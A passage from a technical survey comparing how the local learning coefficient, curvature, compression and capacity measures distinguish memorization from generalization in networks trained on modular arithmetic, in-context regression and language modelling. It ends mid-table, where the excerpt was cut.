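Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the LLC at checkpoints during training, where the network is not at a minimum. To keep the sampler from moving into a lower-loss basin, they let it move only at right angles to the gradient at the checkpoint. They report that the estimates followed the test loss closely, although the sampler used only training data. A reader of the post doubted that the two curves matched so closely. The test loss rose for the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but the reader could find no point on the LLC curve that marked the change. The LLC curve did become steeper, but the falling training loss could explain that.

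Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, provide much better evidence. They trained a two-layer network of 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the pairs and 100 seeds. Each hidden unit squares its input, which makes the network simple enough to analyze mathematically. The training loss fell sharply early on, and training accuracy was almost immediately perfect. The estimated LLC then rose to a peak and declined while validation accuracy climbed sharply. The same pattern appeared with other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Because the decline came after the network had fitted its training data, the reader's objection is weaker here.

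Higher learning rates shortened the delay between memorization and generalization and lowered the peak of the LLC curve. Cullen and colleagues suggest, without deriving it, that larger steps steer training away from complicated solutions.

They also tracked the Hessian trace, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures over all directions in weight space. It followed the LLC closely until the end of grokking, and both peaked before validation accuracy rose. After training and validation accuracy levelled off, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues infer that continued training removed directions the network did not need and made the loss steeper along the remaining ones.

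The bias from the sampler's restoring term may explain why the curves for the estimate and the trace agreed for so long. Cullen and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 5, so a direction with curvature k far below 1/6 contributes only about 3k to the estimate. If most directions are that flat, the estimate is about three times the trace. The curves can separate once the curvature concentrates in fewer directions. For example, 100 directions of curvature 0.01 have a trace of 1 and an estimate of 2.8, while five directions of curvature 0.5 have a trace of 2.5 and an estimate of 1.9.

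The choice of nβ matters as much as the choice of γ. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes LLC estimates for a smaller network on the same task, also trained on 40% of the pairs, with the same γ but an nβ of 2. The setting that Lau and colleagues recommend gives about 160 for these 1,124 examples. With γ = 5 and perfect sampling, the contribution of a single direction would be:

| nβ | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.1 | Curvature 0.01 |
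|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 0.429 | 0.188 | 0.028 |
| 160 | 0.485 | 0.381 | 0.121 |

The true contribution is 0.5 in every case. Two studies of the same network could therefore report LLCs that differ by a factor of ten or more. When Cullen and colleagues varied γ and the sampler's step size on one trained model, their estimates also differed by orders of magnitude. They keep these settings fixed across runs and compare only relative values.

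### Predicting the time to grok

If grokking is a move from a basin with high free energy to one with low free energy, the size of the drop might predict how long grokking takes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested a law borrowed from chemistry, in which the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy. With 1,124 training pairs and a training loss near zero both before and after grokking, that change is about 7 times the change in the LLC.

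Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked, and estimated the LLC before and after the transition in those 168. The logarithm of the time to grok fell as the change in free energy grew, but the relation was weak, with a low R² (the share of the variation that a straight line explains). The paper defines this change as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which is positive when the free energy falls, but describes it as negative. The negative slope supports a link between larger drops and faster transitions only if the plot shows drops as positive values.

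A second test used 60 very small networks that pass through several transitions while learning to pack many features into few units. The slope was positive with one method of detecting the transitions and negative with a simpler one. Lakkapragada calls this result inconclusive.

The chemical law gives a reason to expect a weak relation, because it depends on the height of the barrier between the starting and final states, whereas Lakkapragada measured the difference in free energy between those states. Two basins that differ greatly in free energy can have either a low or a high barrier between them. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work. The test also excludes the networks that never grokked, which have the longest waiting times.

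### Formulas for memorizing and generalizing networks

Cullen and colleagues derived exact LLC formulas for their network, which has 2p inputs, K hidden units and p outputs. If every solution satisfied the formulas' assumptions, one could determine without sampling whether the rule has the lower coefficient.

For the memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the first layer stays frozen at its random initial weights and only the second layer learns. Each output is then a linear regression on the K hidden units, and the LLC is ½p·min(l, K), where l is the number of independent patterns that the random units can produce across the data. They give a range of ½p(2p − 1) to ½pK for the usual widths. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the upper end should apply, because the hidden units can produce 2,809 independent patterns over the 2,809 pairs, so 1,024 random units are almost certainly independent.

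For the generalizing solution, all the weights can move. Each hidden unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. Multiplying a unit's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 100 leaves the function unchanged, so only 3p − 1 of its 3p directions change the function. Each of these adds 1/2 to the LLC. If all K units are different and in general position, the LLC is ½K(3p − 1).

Cullen and colleagues do not put the two numbers side by side. For the network in their main experiment, the values are:

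| Solution | LLC |
|---|---|
| Memorizing, first layer frozen | at most 27,136 |
| Generalizing, 1,024 different units | 80,896 |
| Generalizing, 343 different units | 27,097 |
| Generalizing, 130 different units | 10,270 |

So the formulas give the rule an LLC about three times that of the table, whereas the theory of grokking requires the rule to have the lower one. The value for the rule is close to the maximum possible, 81,408, which is half the network's 162,816 weights. Under this formula, the solution has almost no freedom beyond the rescaling of each unit.

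The order reverses if the trained network contains many copies of the same units. Cullen and colleagues note that the formula then applies with K replaced by the number of distinct units, under similar assumptions. The rule has the lower LLC if it uses at most 343 distinct units, about a third of the total. This is plausible because there are 26 frequencies at modulus 53, and 130 units would be enough if each frequency needed five distinct units, as in the hand-built network of Pearce and colleagues. Gromov's finding that wider networks contain extra copies of the same features also supports this. But the lower LLC then depends on how much the trained network repeats units, which the formula does not predict.

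The two formulas also describe different models. Freezing the first layer removes directions in the real network's weight space, and changing a memorizing network's first-layer weights would usually change its loss, so its LLC in the full network could be higher than 27,136. The network with a frozen first layer also can't fit the training set exactly, because each output has about 1,124 targets but only 1,024 weights.

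At this width, the formula for the generalizing solution also gives too high an LLC, 80,896, because it counts every change to the function that could matter on arbitrary inputs. Modular addition has only 2,809 possible inputs with 53 outputs each, so the LLC at a smooth solution that fits all of them exactly can't exceed half the number of output values, or about 74,400. The sampler uses only the training pairs, which lowers the limit to just under 30,000. A table and a rule with no repeated structure could both reach that limit, so the rule has a lower LLC on the training data only if its weights contain some special structure, such as copied units.

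The experiments show the decline that the theory of grokking predicts. They can't test the absolute values that the formulas give, because the estimates depend on the sampler settings, but they can test how the LLC changes with the size of the network. Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew linearly with p, as the formula for the generalizing solution predicts. But the upper limit for the memorizing solution is also linear in p at a fixed width, so linear growth alone doesn't show that the network learned the rule. Panickssery and Vaintrob's control is more informative because its estimates grew quadratically.

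### Wider networks

The two groups report different effects of width on the LLC. Panickssery and Vaintrob's largest network had more than three times as many parameters as their smallest, but its LLC estimates were only slightly higher. Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width generalized. They conclude that a wide network is not just a narrow one with redundant units added.

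If the LLC of a rule hardly depends on width, one threshold can separate rules from memorized tables in networks of different sizes. If it grows in proportion to width, a wide network that has learned the rule can have a higher LLC than a narrow one that has memorized the data.

The networks differed in architecture, and probably in how completely training removed unused parts. Cullen and colleagues used very weak weight decay, which may leave many units that contribute a little to the output. The LLC can also grow with width when the added units are copies of existing ones. If two copies of a unit move their input weights in opposite directions, the change in the output is small but not zero, so the extra unit can raise the LLC. Counting the distinct units in the trained networks would show how much of the growth comes from copies.

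The LLC can also be lower for a memorizing solution than for a generalizing one when the two have different architectures. Lakkapragada found this on a sine-fitting task, comparing a wide rectifier network that memorized the data with a linear model that generalized using sines and cosines as inputs. Lakkapragada attributes the memorizing network's lower LLC to its many redundant weight settings, but reports the result only in a footnote, without the data.

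## In-context regression, where both solutions are known in advance

Nanda and colleagues had to find the rule inside a network before they could measure how much of it the network had learned. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) did not need this step in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, because their task has known formulas for both the memorizing and the general solution. They measured a network's distance from each solution as the average squared difference between the network's predictions and the formula's.

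Each task is a hidden list of 8 numbers, w. A transformer reads up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of 8 random numbers and y is w·x plus random noise, and predicts each y from the pairs before it. To do this, it has to infer w from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning because the network adapts to the task without any change to its weights.

Raventós and colleagues trained a network only on a pool of M randomly drawn tasks. Every training sequence had new inputs and new noise, so the network couldn't memorize answers, but it could memorize the tasks. Memorizing the tasks is the lookup solution here. It predicts well on new sequences from the pool, so testing on those would not reveal it, but it predicts badly on tasks outside the pool.

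### Two formulas

Both solutions estimate w from the examples so far, then multiply the estimate by the next x. The stored-pool solution takes a weighted average of the M tasks, in which task i has the weight

exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance. No other predictor has a lower average loss on the training tasks.

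Ridge regression stores no tasks. If the rows of X are the inputs so far and y lists their outputs, its estimate is

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares pulled slightly toward zero. It is the best predictor when tasks come from the whole normal distribution that supplied the pool.

A case with one number instead of eight shows the difference. Suppose the pool contains only the tasks 1 and −1, σ² is 0.25, every x is 1, and the noise happens to be zero. The estimates are:

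| True task | Examples seen | Stored pool | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the pool) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in the pool) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 (new) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 (new) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The stored pool is almost exactly right on a stored task after one example. On the new task, it settles on the nearest stored value, which is wrong, and further examples only increase its confidence in that value.

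### The size of the pool

The main transformer of Raventós and colleagues, which had eight layers, matched the stored-pool formula when trained on up to about 64 tasks. With larger pools it moved toward ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the stored-pool formula would, but its loss on the training tasks was higher than it had to be.

The effect of training on more sequences per task reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, moving the network toward the stored pool below that threshold and toward ridge regression above it. A smaller network had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and four times as much training didn't shift it. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, as expected if it penalizes the stored pool more, but it also made the predictions less accurate.

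A network that stored the tasks only roughly might look as if it had learned a general method. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred each stored task into a cloud of nearby tasks, using the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still predicted better than a method based on this blurred pool. They also found that networks trained on large pools lay in the same loss basin as a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks, while high-loss barriers separated that network from those trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports a similar pattern without noise. Transformers did about as well as a method based on the stored pool when there were few tasks, and better when there were many.

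### A general solution that training loses

Below the threshold, the distance to ridge regression fell early in training and later rose again. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this temporary general solution in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, without weight decay. Each larger pool contained all the tasks in the smaller ones.

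| Tasks in the pool | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Solution at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | stored pool |
| 64 | 9,200 | stored pool |
| 128 | 14,700 | stored pool |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge regression |

With fewer than 6 tasks, networks moved almost directly to the stored-pool solution. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the stored pool. With 362 or more, networks approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

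Carroll and colleagues also recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences at about 2,200 points in training, then found the main directions in which the predictions varied. The second strongest direction separated the stored-pool solution from ridge regression, although the analysis used neither formula. For intermediate pools, the path of the predictions during training bent toward ridge regression before turning toward the stored-pool solution. Random walks can also produce such bends, so Carroll and colleagues trust this one only because the loss on new tasks changed direction at the same time.

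### The LLC of the two solutions

The LLC depends on the architecture, so the two formulas have no LLC of their own. Carroll and colleagues estimated it for fully trained networks, using those trained on small pools to represent the stored pool and those trained on large pools to represent ridge regression. For small pools, the estimate was below the estimate for ridge regression. It rose as the pool grew, and crossed the ridge regression estimate at about the pool sizes where the temporary general solution first appeared. This is expected if storing each task constrains the network further.

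The estimate stopped rising once the pool exceeded 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues found surprising. They suggest that the trained networks may only partly implement the stored pool. The sampler had not fully converged for the final networks with small pools, so the estimates for those pools are less reliable.

The estimates during training, which appear only in an appendix, give weaker support. For some pools of intermediate size, the LLC jumped at about the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest, as expected if the network was replacing a simple solution with a complicated one. For larger intermediate pools, the jump was small or absent, although the LLC stayed above that of the network trained on unlimited tasks. The LLC also fell late in training in all the networks, which could hide a switch between solutions at the same time. The evidence that memorizing the pool gives a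 higher LLC therefore comes mainly from comparing finished networks, and only partly from tracking a single network during training.

A rising LLC doesn't by itself indicate memorization either. In an earlier study that Carroll and colleagues build on, the LLC rose when a network trained on unlimited tasks first learned to use the examples in its input.

### Lower loss for higher complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the drift with the free-energy trade-off, in which loss matters more relative to complexity as the number of examples grows. If ridge regression has a loss 0.001 higher and an LLC 50 lower than the stored pool, a Bayesian learner would prefer ridge regression until it had seen about 670,000 examples. A larger pool covers the space of tasks more densely, which shrinks the loss gap, and takes more weights to store, which widens the LLC gap. With a loss gap of 0.0001 and an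 LLC gap of 100, the learner would switch at about 16.6 million examples.

For very small pools, memorizing the pool gives both lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge regression, so there is no tradeoff between loss and complexity. For intermediate pools, the learner should start with ridge regression and switch to memorization later. For large pools, training should end before the switch.

This explains the order of events well but not why the drift stops. The theory implies that networks eventually adopt the stored-pool solution for any finite pool, yet those trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of leaving ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to change late in training, but reach no firm conclusion. Storage alone is unlikely to be the limit, since 362 tasks are only 2,896 numbers. Carroll and colleagues also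 present the theory only as an analogy for gradient descent.

In the regression task, complexity rises as training continues and the network loses the general solution, which is the reverse of grokking. The training data come from a fixed pool, so ridge regression can never fit them as well as a solution that memorizes the pool. In modular addition, by contrast, a lookup table and the Fourier rule both fit every training example. Whether long training favours the simpler solution therefore depends on whether that solution fits the training data as well as the alternative. Carroll and colleagues note that their tradeoff between loss and complexity doesn't account for grokking, although smaller terms in the free energy might.

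The last checkpoint may therefore be neither the simplest nor the most general. With 128 tasks, the checkpoint that did best on new tasks came at step 14,700, a tenth of the way through the run, and selecting the checkpoint with the lowest training loss would have discarded it.

### Predicting the solution from fit and complexity

The LLC account is qualitative because nobody can compute the LLC of a formula. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the trade-off by estimating the complexity of the two ideal predictors as the size of a compressed file, independently of the trained network. It covers regression and two other tasks, predicting the next colour after seeing balls drawn from an urn and learning labels for items. Each task has a predictor that stores the training pool and a general one that doesn't.

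To estimate a predictor's complexity, they:

1. Wrote it as a short Python program and removed comments and unneeded spaces.
2. Added any numbers it needs, such as the full list of stored tasks, recorded as differences between successive values.
3. Compressed the bundle with four standard programs and kept the smallest result, in bits.

They left out the software library that both predictors call, because it would add the same amount to each. This ignores the possibility that some library operations are much harder for a transformer than others.

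The model then predicts the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The weight on the stored pool is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 · (K_pool^β − K_general^β)

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the stored pool's advantage in average training loss, and each K is a compressed size. If η is zero, the two predictors have equal weight. Training increases the loss term while the complexity term stays fixed, so the weight moves toward the stored pool.

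Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants α, β and γ to the network's predictions. The constant γ sets how much an advantage in loss counts, α makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps, and β is an exponent that shrinks the complexity penalty. For example, 128 stored tasks of 8 numbers take 32,768 bits at 32 bits per number, but would count as about 181 if β were 0.5.

They fitted the constants separately for each of the 72 combinations of task and network settings. Each combination covered 11 training runs with pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks, and they held out 20% of the pairs of pool size and training time to check the fit.

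| Task | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation of predicted weight with the network's relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Item labels | 92% agreement | 0.98 |
| Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The relative distance in the last column is 0 when the network matches the general predictor and 1 when it matches the stored pool. The fit did not use this distance directly, so the close correlation is good evidence that the model captures when networks change from one solution to the other. The model applies only after early training, once a mixture of the two predictors describes the network well.

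The model's match to the networks depends heavily on its constants, though. Without β, the model penalized complexity far more than the network did, and without α it predicted memorization much too early. In three of the item-label settings, the two compressed sizes were nearly equal, but the networks strongly favoured memorizing small pools. Wurgaft and colleagues got a good match there only after multiplying the general predictor's size by 5.

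The results also don't show that compressed size is the right measure of complexity. Random task parameters hardly compress, so the compressed size of the stored pool is roughly proportional to the number of tasks. The penalty raises that size to the power β, so it grows roughly as a power of the number of tasks. The published tests remove constants from the formula but don't replace compressed size with a simpler measure such as the number of tasks. The match therefore supports a penalty that grows with the pool, which the LLC account also predicts.

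The fitted β fell as the networks' middle layers became wider, and wider networks memorized more. Compressed size depends only on the predictor, so β has to account for how hard that predictor is for a particular network. Wurgaft and colleagues call this simple link between compressed size and difficulty a crucial limitation, and suggest improving it with measures such as the LLC.

### Whether the general solution lasts

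Setting η to zero gives the training time at which the stored pool takes over. This time should grow faster than the number of tasks, and it did in the urn experiments, where Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks for up to 10 million steps. At the largest pools, the switch came later than predicted. Its timing was also sensitive to how they lowered the learning rate.

They therefore dispute the claim of Raventós and colleagues that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors, but approached the stored pool faster. Suppose the two predictors are 1 apart, and a network's distance to ridge regression falls from 0.30 to 0.25 while its distance to the stored pool falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The relative distance rises from 0.20 to 0.225, even though the network has moved closer to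 ridge regression.

Both descriptions of such a run are correct, and they differ only in what they imply would happen next. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the distance to ridge regression to start growing eventually, but their 100,000-step runs were too short to show this for those pools. In their formula, the takeover time can also approach infinity if the pool is so large that the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

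## Language models, where stored and general computation share the weights

A language model uses the same weights to store passages of text and individual facts and to apply general rules, such as those of grammar. A complexity measure that returns one number for the whole network combines the two, so if the number rises during training, the model may have stored more passages, learned another rule, or both. Small networks trained on data with some wrong answers also combine a lookup table with a rule, but there the experimenter has a list of the wrong answers. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, so it is more useful to ask which part of the weights stores particular text and which part performs general computation.

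The random-label control is also less useful for language models. A model trained on random text learns only a lookup table, so the control measures how much the network can store, but not how much of that capacity a model trained on real text uses for storage.

### Rounding the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether estimated LLCs track the compression of real language models, which the theorem linking the LLC to code length does not establish. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. Pythia's developers published copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from many points in training, and the experiments used those from steps 2,000 to 90,000.

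Urdshals and colleagues measured compressibility by the coarsest rounding a model tolerates:

1. Choose a limit m and move any weight outside the range from −m to m to the nearer end.
2. Round every weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values in that range, including zero.
3. Search for the m that gives the rounded model the lowest loss.
4. Find the smallest number of rounding levels that raises the loss by no more than 0.5.

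A model that needs more levels is less compressible. The tolerance of 0.5 is generous because, with natural logarithms, it lets the typical probability of the correct next token fall by about 39%. Urdshals and colleagues chose it because the loss curves bend near that point, and other tolerances gave similar results.

Within each model, the number of levels rose with the estimated LLC, and the relationship was close to linear over a large part of training (R² ≥ 0.98). The fits exclude checkpoints outside the linear part, so the high R² partly reflects that choice.

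The theory instead predicts that the number of bits per weight (the logarithm of the number of levels) should be proportional to the LLC. The two relationships are hard to distinguish over a narrow range. Between 8 and 12 levels, for example, the logarithm at the midpoint differs from a straight line by only about 1%.

The theory's formula, (λ/d) log2(1/ε) bits per weight, gives values that are far too small. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds. With an LLC of 500 and 6.9 billion weights, the formula gives about 0.00000007 bits per weight, but specifying one of three values takes about 1.6 bits. The experiment therefore supports the trend but not the formula. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values for large networks among the problems with LLC estimation.

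The sampler settings probably account for part of the gap. Urdshals and colleagues used a restoring strength γ of 300 and an nβ of 30. With these values, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.045 to the estimate instead of the true 0.5, even under perfect sampling. They also ran the sampler for only 100 or 200 steps, while Lau and colleagues used 10,000 to 50,000. Even with so few steps, one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end processor.

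### Where the agreement weakens

Urdshals and colleagues also tried other ways of damaging or shrinking the models, with less regular results:

| Change to the model | Relation to the LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the best limit m | Nearly straight over much of training |
| Rounding, with m set to the largest weight | Rises with the LLC, but less straight |
| Deleting weak singular values in some layers | Mostly as expected, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model |
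| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerate less noise |
| Adding equal noise to every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining briefly | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

Of these methods, deleting singular values is the most similar to effective rank and to the compression procedure of DeMoss and colleagues. Deleting singular values could hardly shrink the small Pythia models, because it left alone the input and output layers, which contain most of their weights. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that the irregular result for equal noise comes from the weights changing size during training.

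Rounding and the LLC may also agree simply because both change during training. In all but the smallest models, the LLC rose smoothly with the training step, and the plot of rounding levels against the training step looks much like their plot against the LLC. Any quantity that grows steadily during training would correlate with both the LLC and the rounding levels.

The experiment shows that two complexity measures agree, which is useful because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. It doesn't show that either one detects memorization. Over the same training steps, a Pythia model presumably learns more grammar and facts and also memorizes more passages. To separate these effects, one could compare two models with equal loss, only one of which was trained on many repeated passages.

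Urdshals and colleagues point out that a bound based on the whole training text may be too cautious, because much of a model's capacity goes to memorization that a particular ability doesn't need. A model that loses its stored passages under heavy rounding might still reason well, but the rounding would fail a tolerance set on average text.

### Stages of training

The LLC can also be used to divide a training run into periods. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for a language model and for a transformer trained on in-context regression. The division is based on degeneracy, which the LLC measures and which means how freely the weights can change without changing the loss.

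Identifying what a network learned at a boundary on the LLC curve requires a separate test of the network's behaviour. In the regression task, ridge regression provides that test, and the network trained on unlimited tasks gained a general ability as its LLC rose.

Urdshals and colleagues cite two other studies, one on attention heads and one on transformers that sort lists, as evidence that models gain particular abilities at the same time as their LLC changes sharply. If the pattern holds, a language model's LLC should rise whenever the model gains a structure that lowers its loss, whether that structure is a rule or a list of names.

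The LLC of the larger Pythia models climbs smoothly, without such boundaries. This could be because many abilities appear at different times and their effects add up to a smooth curve, or because the sampler is too coarse to detect any one of them. Chen and Murfet give a reason to expect the second, since they find that the estimate hardly responds to weak patterns in the text.

### How many bits a weight can store

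A model's storage capacity limits the size of the lookup table it can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training transformers on random strings, which have no rule to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model can encode a string in 100 bits, it has stored the other 604.

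Morris and colleagues trained models with about 100,000 to 20 million weights for a million steps on datasets of many sizes, with five seeds each. The models stored small datasets completely, but as the dataset grew, the total number of stored bits levelled off. They took the maximum as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, the content of about 35,700 training strings.

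Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the file size but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. The capacities of individual architectures ranged from 2.9 to 4.2. These values are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. On the largest datasets, the models had stored less than their capacity when training ended.

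Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so it can't have stored most of its text. It could still have stored a small selection word for word, so the average can't be used to tell whether it memorized a particular passage.

### Stored text and predictable text

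Real text is partly predictable, so a model can encode a passage in few bits without having stored it. To account for this, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model trained on much more data. If the reference encodes a passage in 200 bits and the model being tested needs only 150, they count 50 bits as stored. If the tested model needs 210, they count zero. A weaker reference would cause more general knowledge to be counted as stored.

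Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token sequences of web text, after removing duplicates. Stored information rose with dataset size up to the models' capacity, then fell as the models began to do better on new text. They call this change grokking, though it appears across models trained on larger and larger datasets, not late in a single training run. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples.

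They also tested whether the models could complete a sequence exactly from its first 32 tokens. For large datasets, the success rate on training sequences fell almost to the rate on unseen sequences. Exact completion is therefore weak evidence of storage when the text is predictable.

Capacity does not determine which solution a network learns. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same method to two-layer transformers on modular division. For modulus 113 and half of all pairs, the lookup table takes about 43,300 bits. Their transformers stored about 0.785 bits per weight, so a network needs about 55,000 weights to hold the table. Networks well above that size still generalized without delay, although they had room to memorize the table first.

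Speed explained the results better. Song and Ye timed how long each network took to fit random labels and how long it took to learn division. Small networks learned the rule before they could have memorized the table. Larger networks memorized faster, and the delay typical of grokking began to appear consistently near the size where the two times were equal, though with a systematic offset. The time to memorize depended mainly on the share of the network's capacity that the table filled. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data to memorize a table that fills a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 for one that fills half.

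Capacity per weight also varies. Song and Ye's figure of 0.785 bits is less than a quarter of Morris and colleagues'. Song and Ye's networks had a different design and learned one random label per input, while Morris and colleagues' models learned every token of a string. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per weight, derived from invented facts, and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. A capacity estimate is safe to apply only to networks, data and training similar to those used to derive it.

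### Sorting directions by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for stored text in a language model by splitting its weight matrices into directions and sorting these by how strongly the loss curves along each. Earlier work had linked memorized examples to high curvature, because a small change to the weights can destroy exact recall. Merullo and colleagues argue that, averaged over many examples, memorization is linked to low curvature instead.

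Suppose that 1,000 passages all use one direction, and the loss on each has a curvature of 1 along it. The average curvature is 1. If only one passage uses another direction, with a curvature of 100, the average along that direction is 0.1. The direction used by the memorized passage therefore looks flat in the average, even though the loss on that passage curves sharply along it.

This also suggests that storing a single passage barely changes an LLC estimate. With the Pythia settings, a direction of curvature 0.1 would add only about 0.005 to the estimate, though a great many such directions could add up.

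Computing every curvature in a model with billions of weights is impossible, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation known as K-FAC. For each weight matrix:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model and record the matrix's inputs and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the main directions of the inputs and of the gradients, and the strength of each.
3. Pair every input direction with every output direction. The curvature of a pair is approximately the product of its two strengths.
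4. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest from the matrix.

They applied this to OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. In the 7-billion-weight version, they kept 60% of the curvature in two matrices in each of three late layers. They tested it on two sets of memorized text: training passages whose last 48 tokens the model reproduced exactly from the 64 before them, and historical quotations that the model finished correctly.

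Two other methods served as comparisons. One deletes weak singular values from one layer. The other, an existing method called Balanced Subnet, learns from a list of passages which individual weights to remove. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, measures the damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

| Version of the model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
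|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature pairs deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Weak singular values deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The quotations are the stronger test because none of the methods was tuned on them. Balanced Subnet mostly removed passages like those on its list, while the curvature method also removed text nobody had identified. Deleting weak singular values worked almost as well in this model, without curvature data. In the 1-billion-weight version, it left 39.6% of the quotations intact, compared with 27.7% for the curvature method.

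The curvature method depends partly on labels, since Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. All the edits also made the model worse on ordinary text. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if the model completed it exactly, so some of these passages may have been predictable rather than stored, although they removed near-identical ones.

Merullo and colleagues ran a cleaner test on an image classifier. They trained it with random labels on 10% of the images, so they knew which answers it could only have memorized. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. After they deleted low-curvature pairs in the first and last layers, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network already had a general method for the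 mislabeled images, but the memorized labels had overridden it.

### Arithmetic among the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues then tested what else the edited language model had lost:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
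| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The loss of facts fits the explanation, since few passages use any particular fact. Accuracy fell by at most a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but by 78% on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive.

Arithmetic is harder to classify as stored or general. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, then gave 220 instead of 260. The original model may store sums as separate facts, or it may compute them with a precise general circuit that few passages use. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish these explanations.

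Average curvature depends on how much of the text uses a direction. A circuit that adds any two numbers correctly would have low curvature if sums were rare in the sample, and high curvature if the text were made only of sums. A stored passage repeated thousands of times could also have high curvature, as shared computation does. Sorting by curvature therefore separates widely used directions from rarely used ones, which matches the difference between rules and tables only when rules are common and stored items are rare.

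Judging by a study of image generators, average curvature is also a poor guide to individual items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how the loss curves as the input image changes, not as the weights change. The training step at which this curvature began to differ between training images and held-out ones marked the model's shift to memorizing, but the curvature at a single image didn't indicate how often the generator copied it.

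## The measures tested against one another

Experiments so far have mostly computed one or two of the four measures at a time. The table below compares all four. The timing column describes small networks trained on modular arithmetic, and the description length is the estimate DeMoss and colleagues made by compressing the weights.

| Measure | What it needs | Effect of rescaling the weights without changing the function | Cost | Movement around the grokking onset | Main known failure |
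|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Weights | Changes | One pass over the weights | Usually falls before and through the onset under weight decay | Networks can also grok while it rises |
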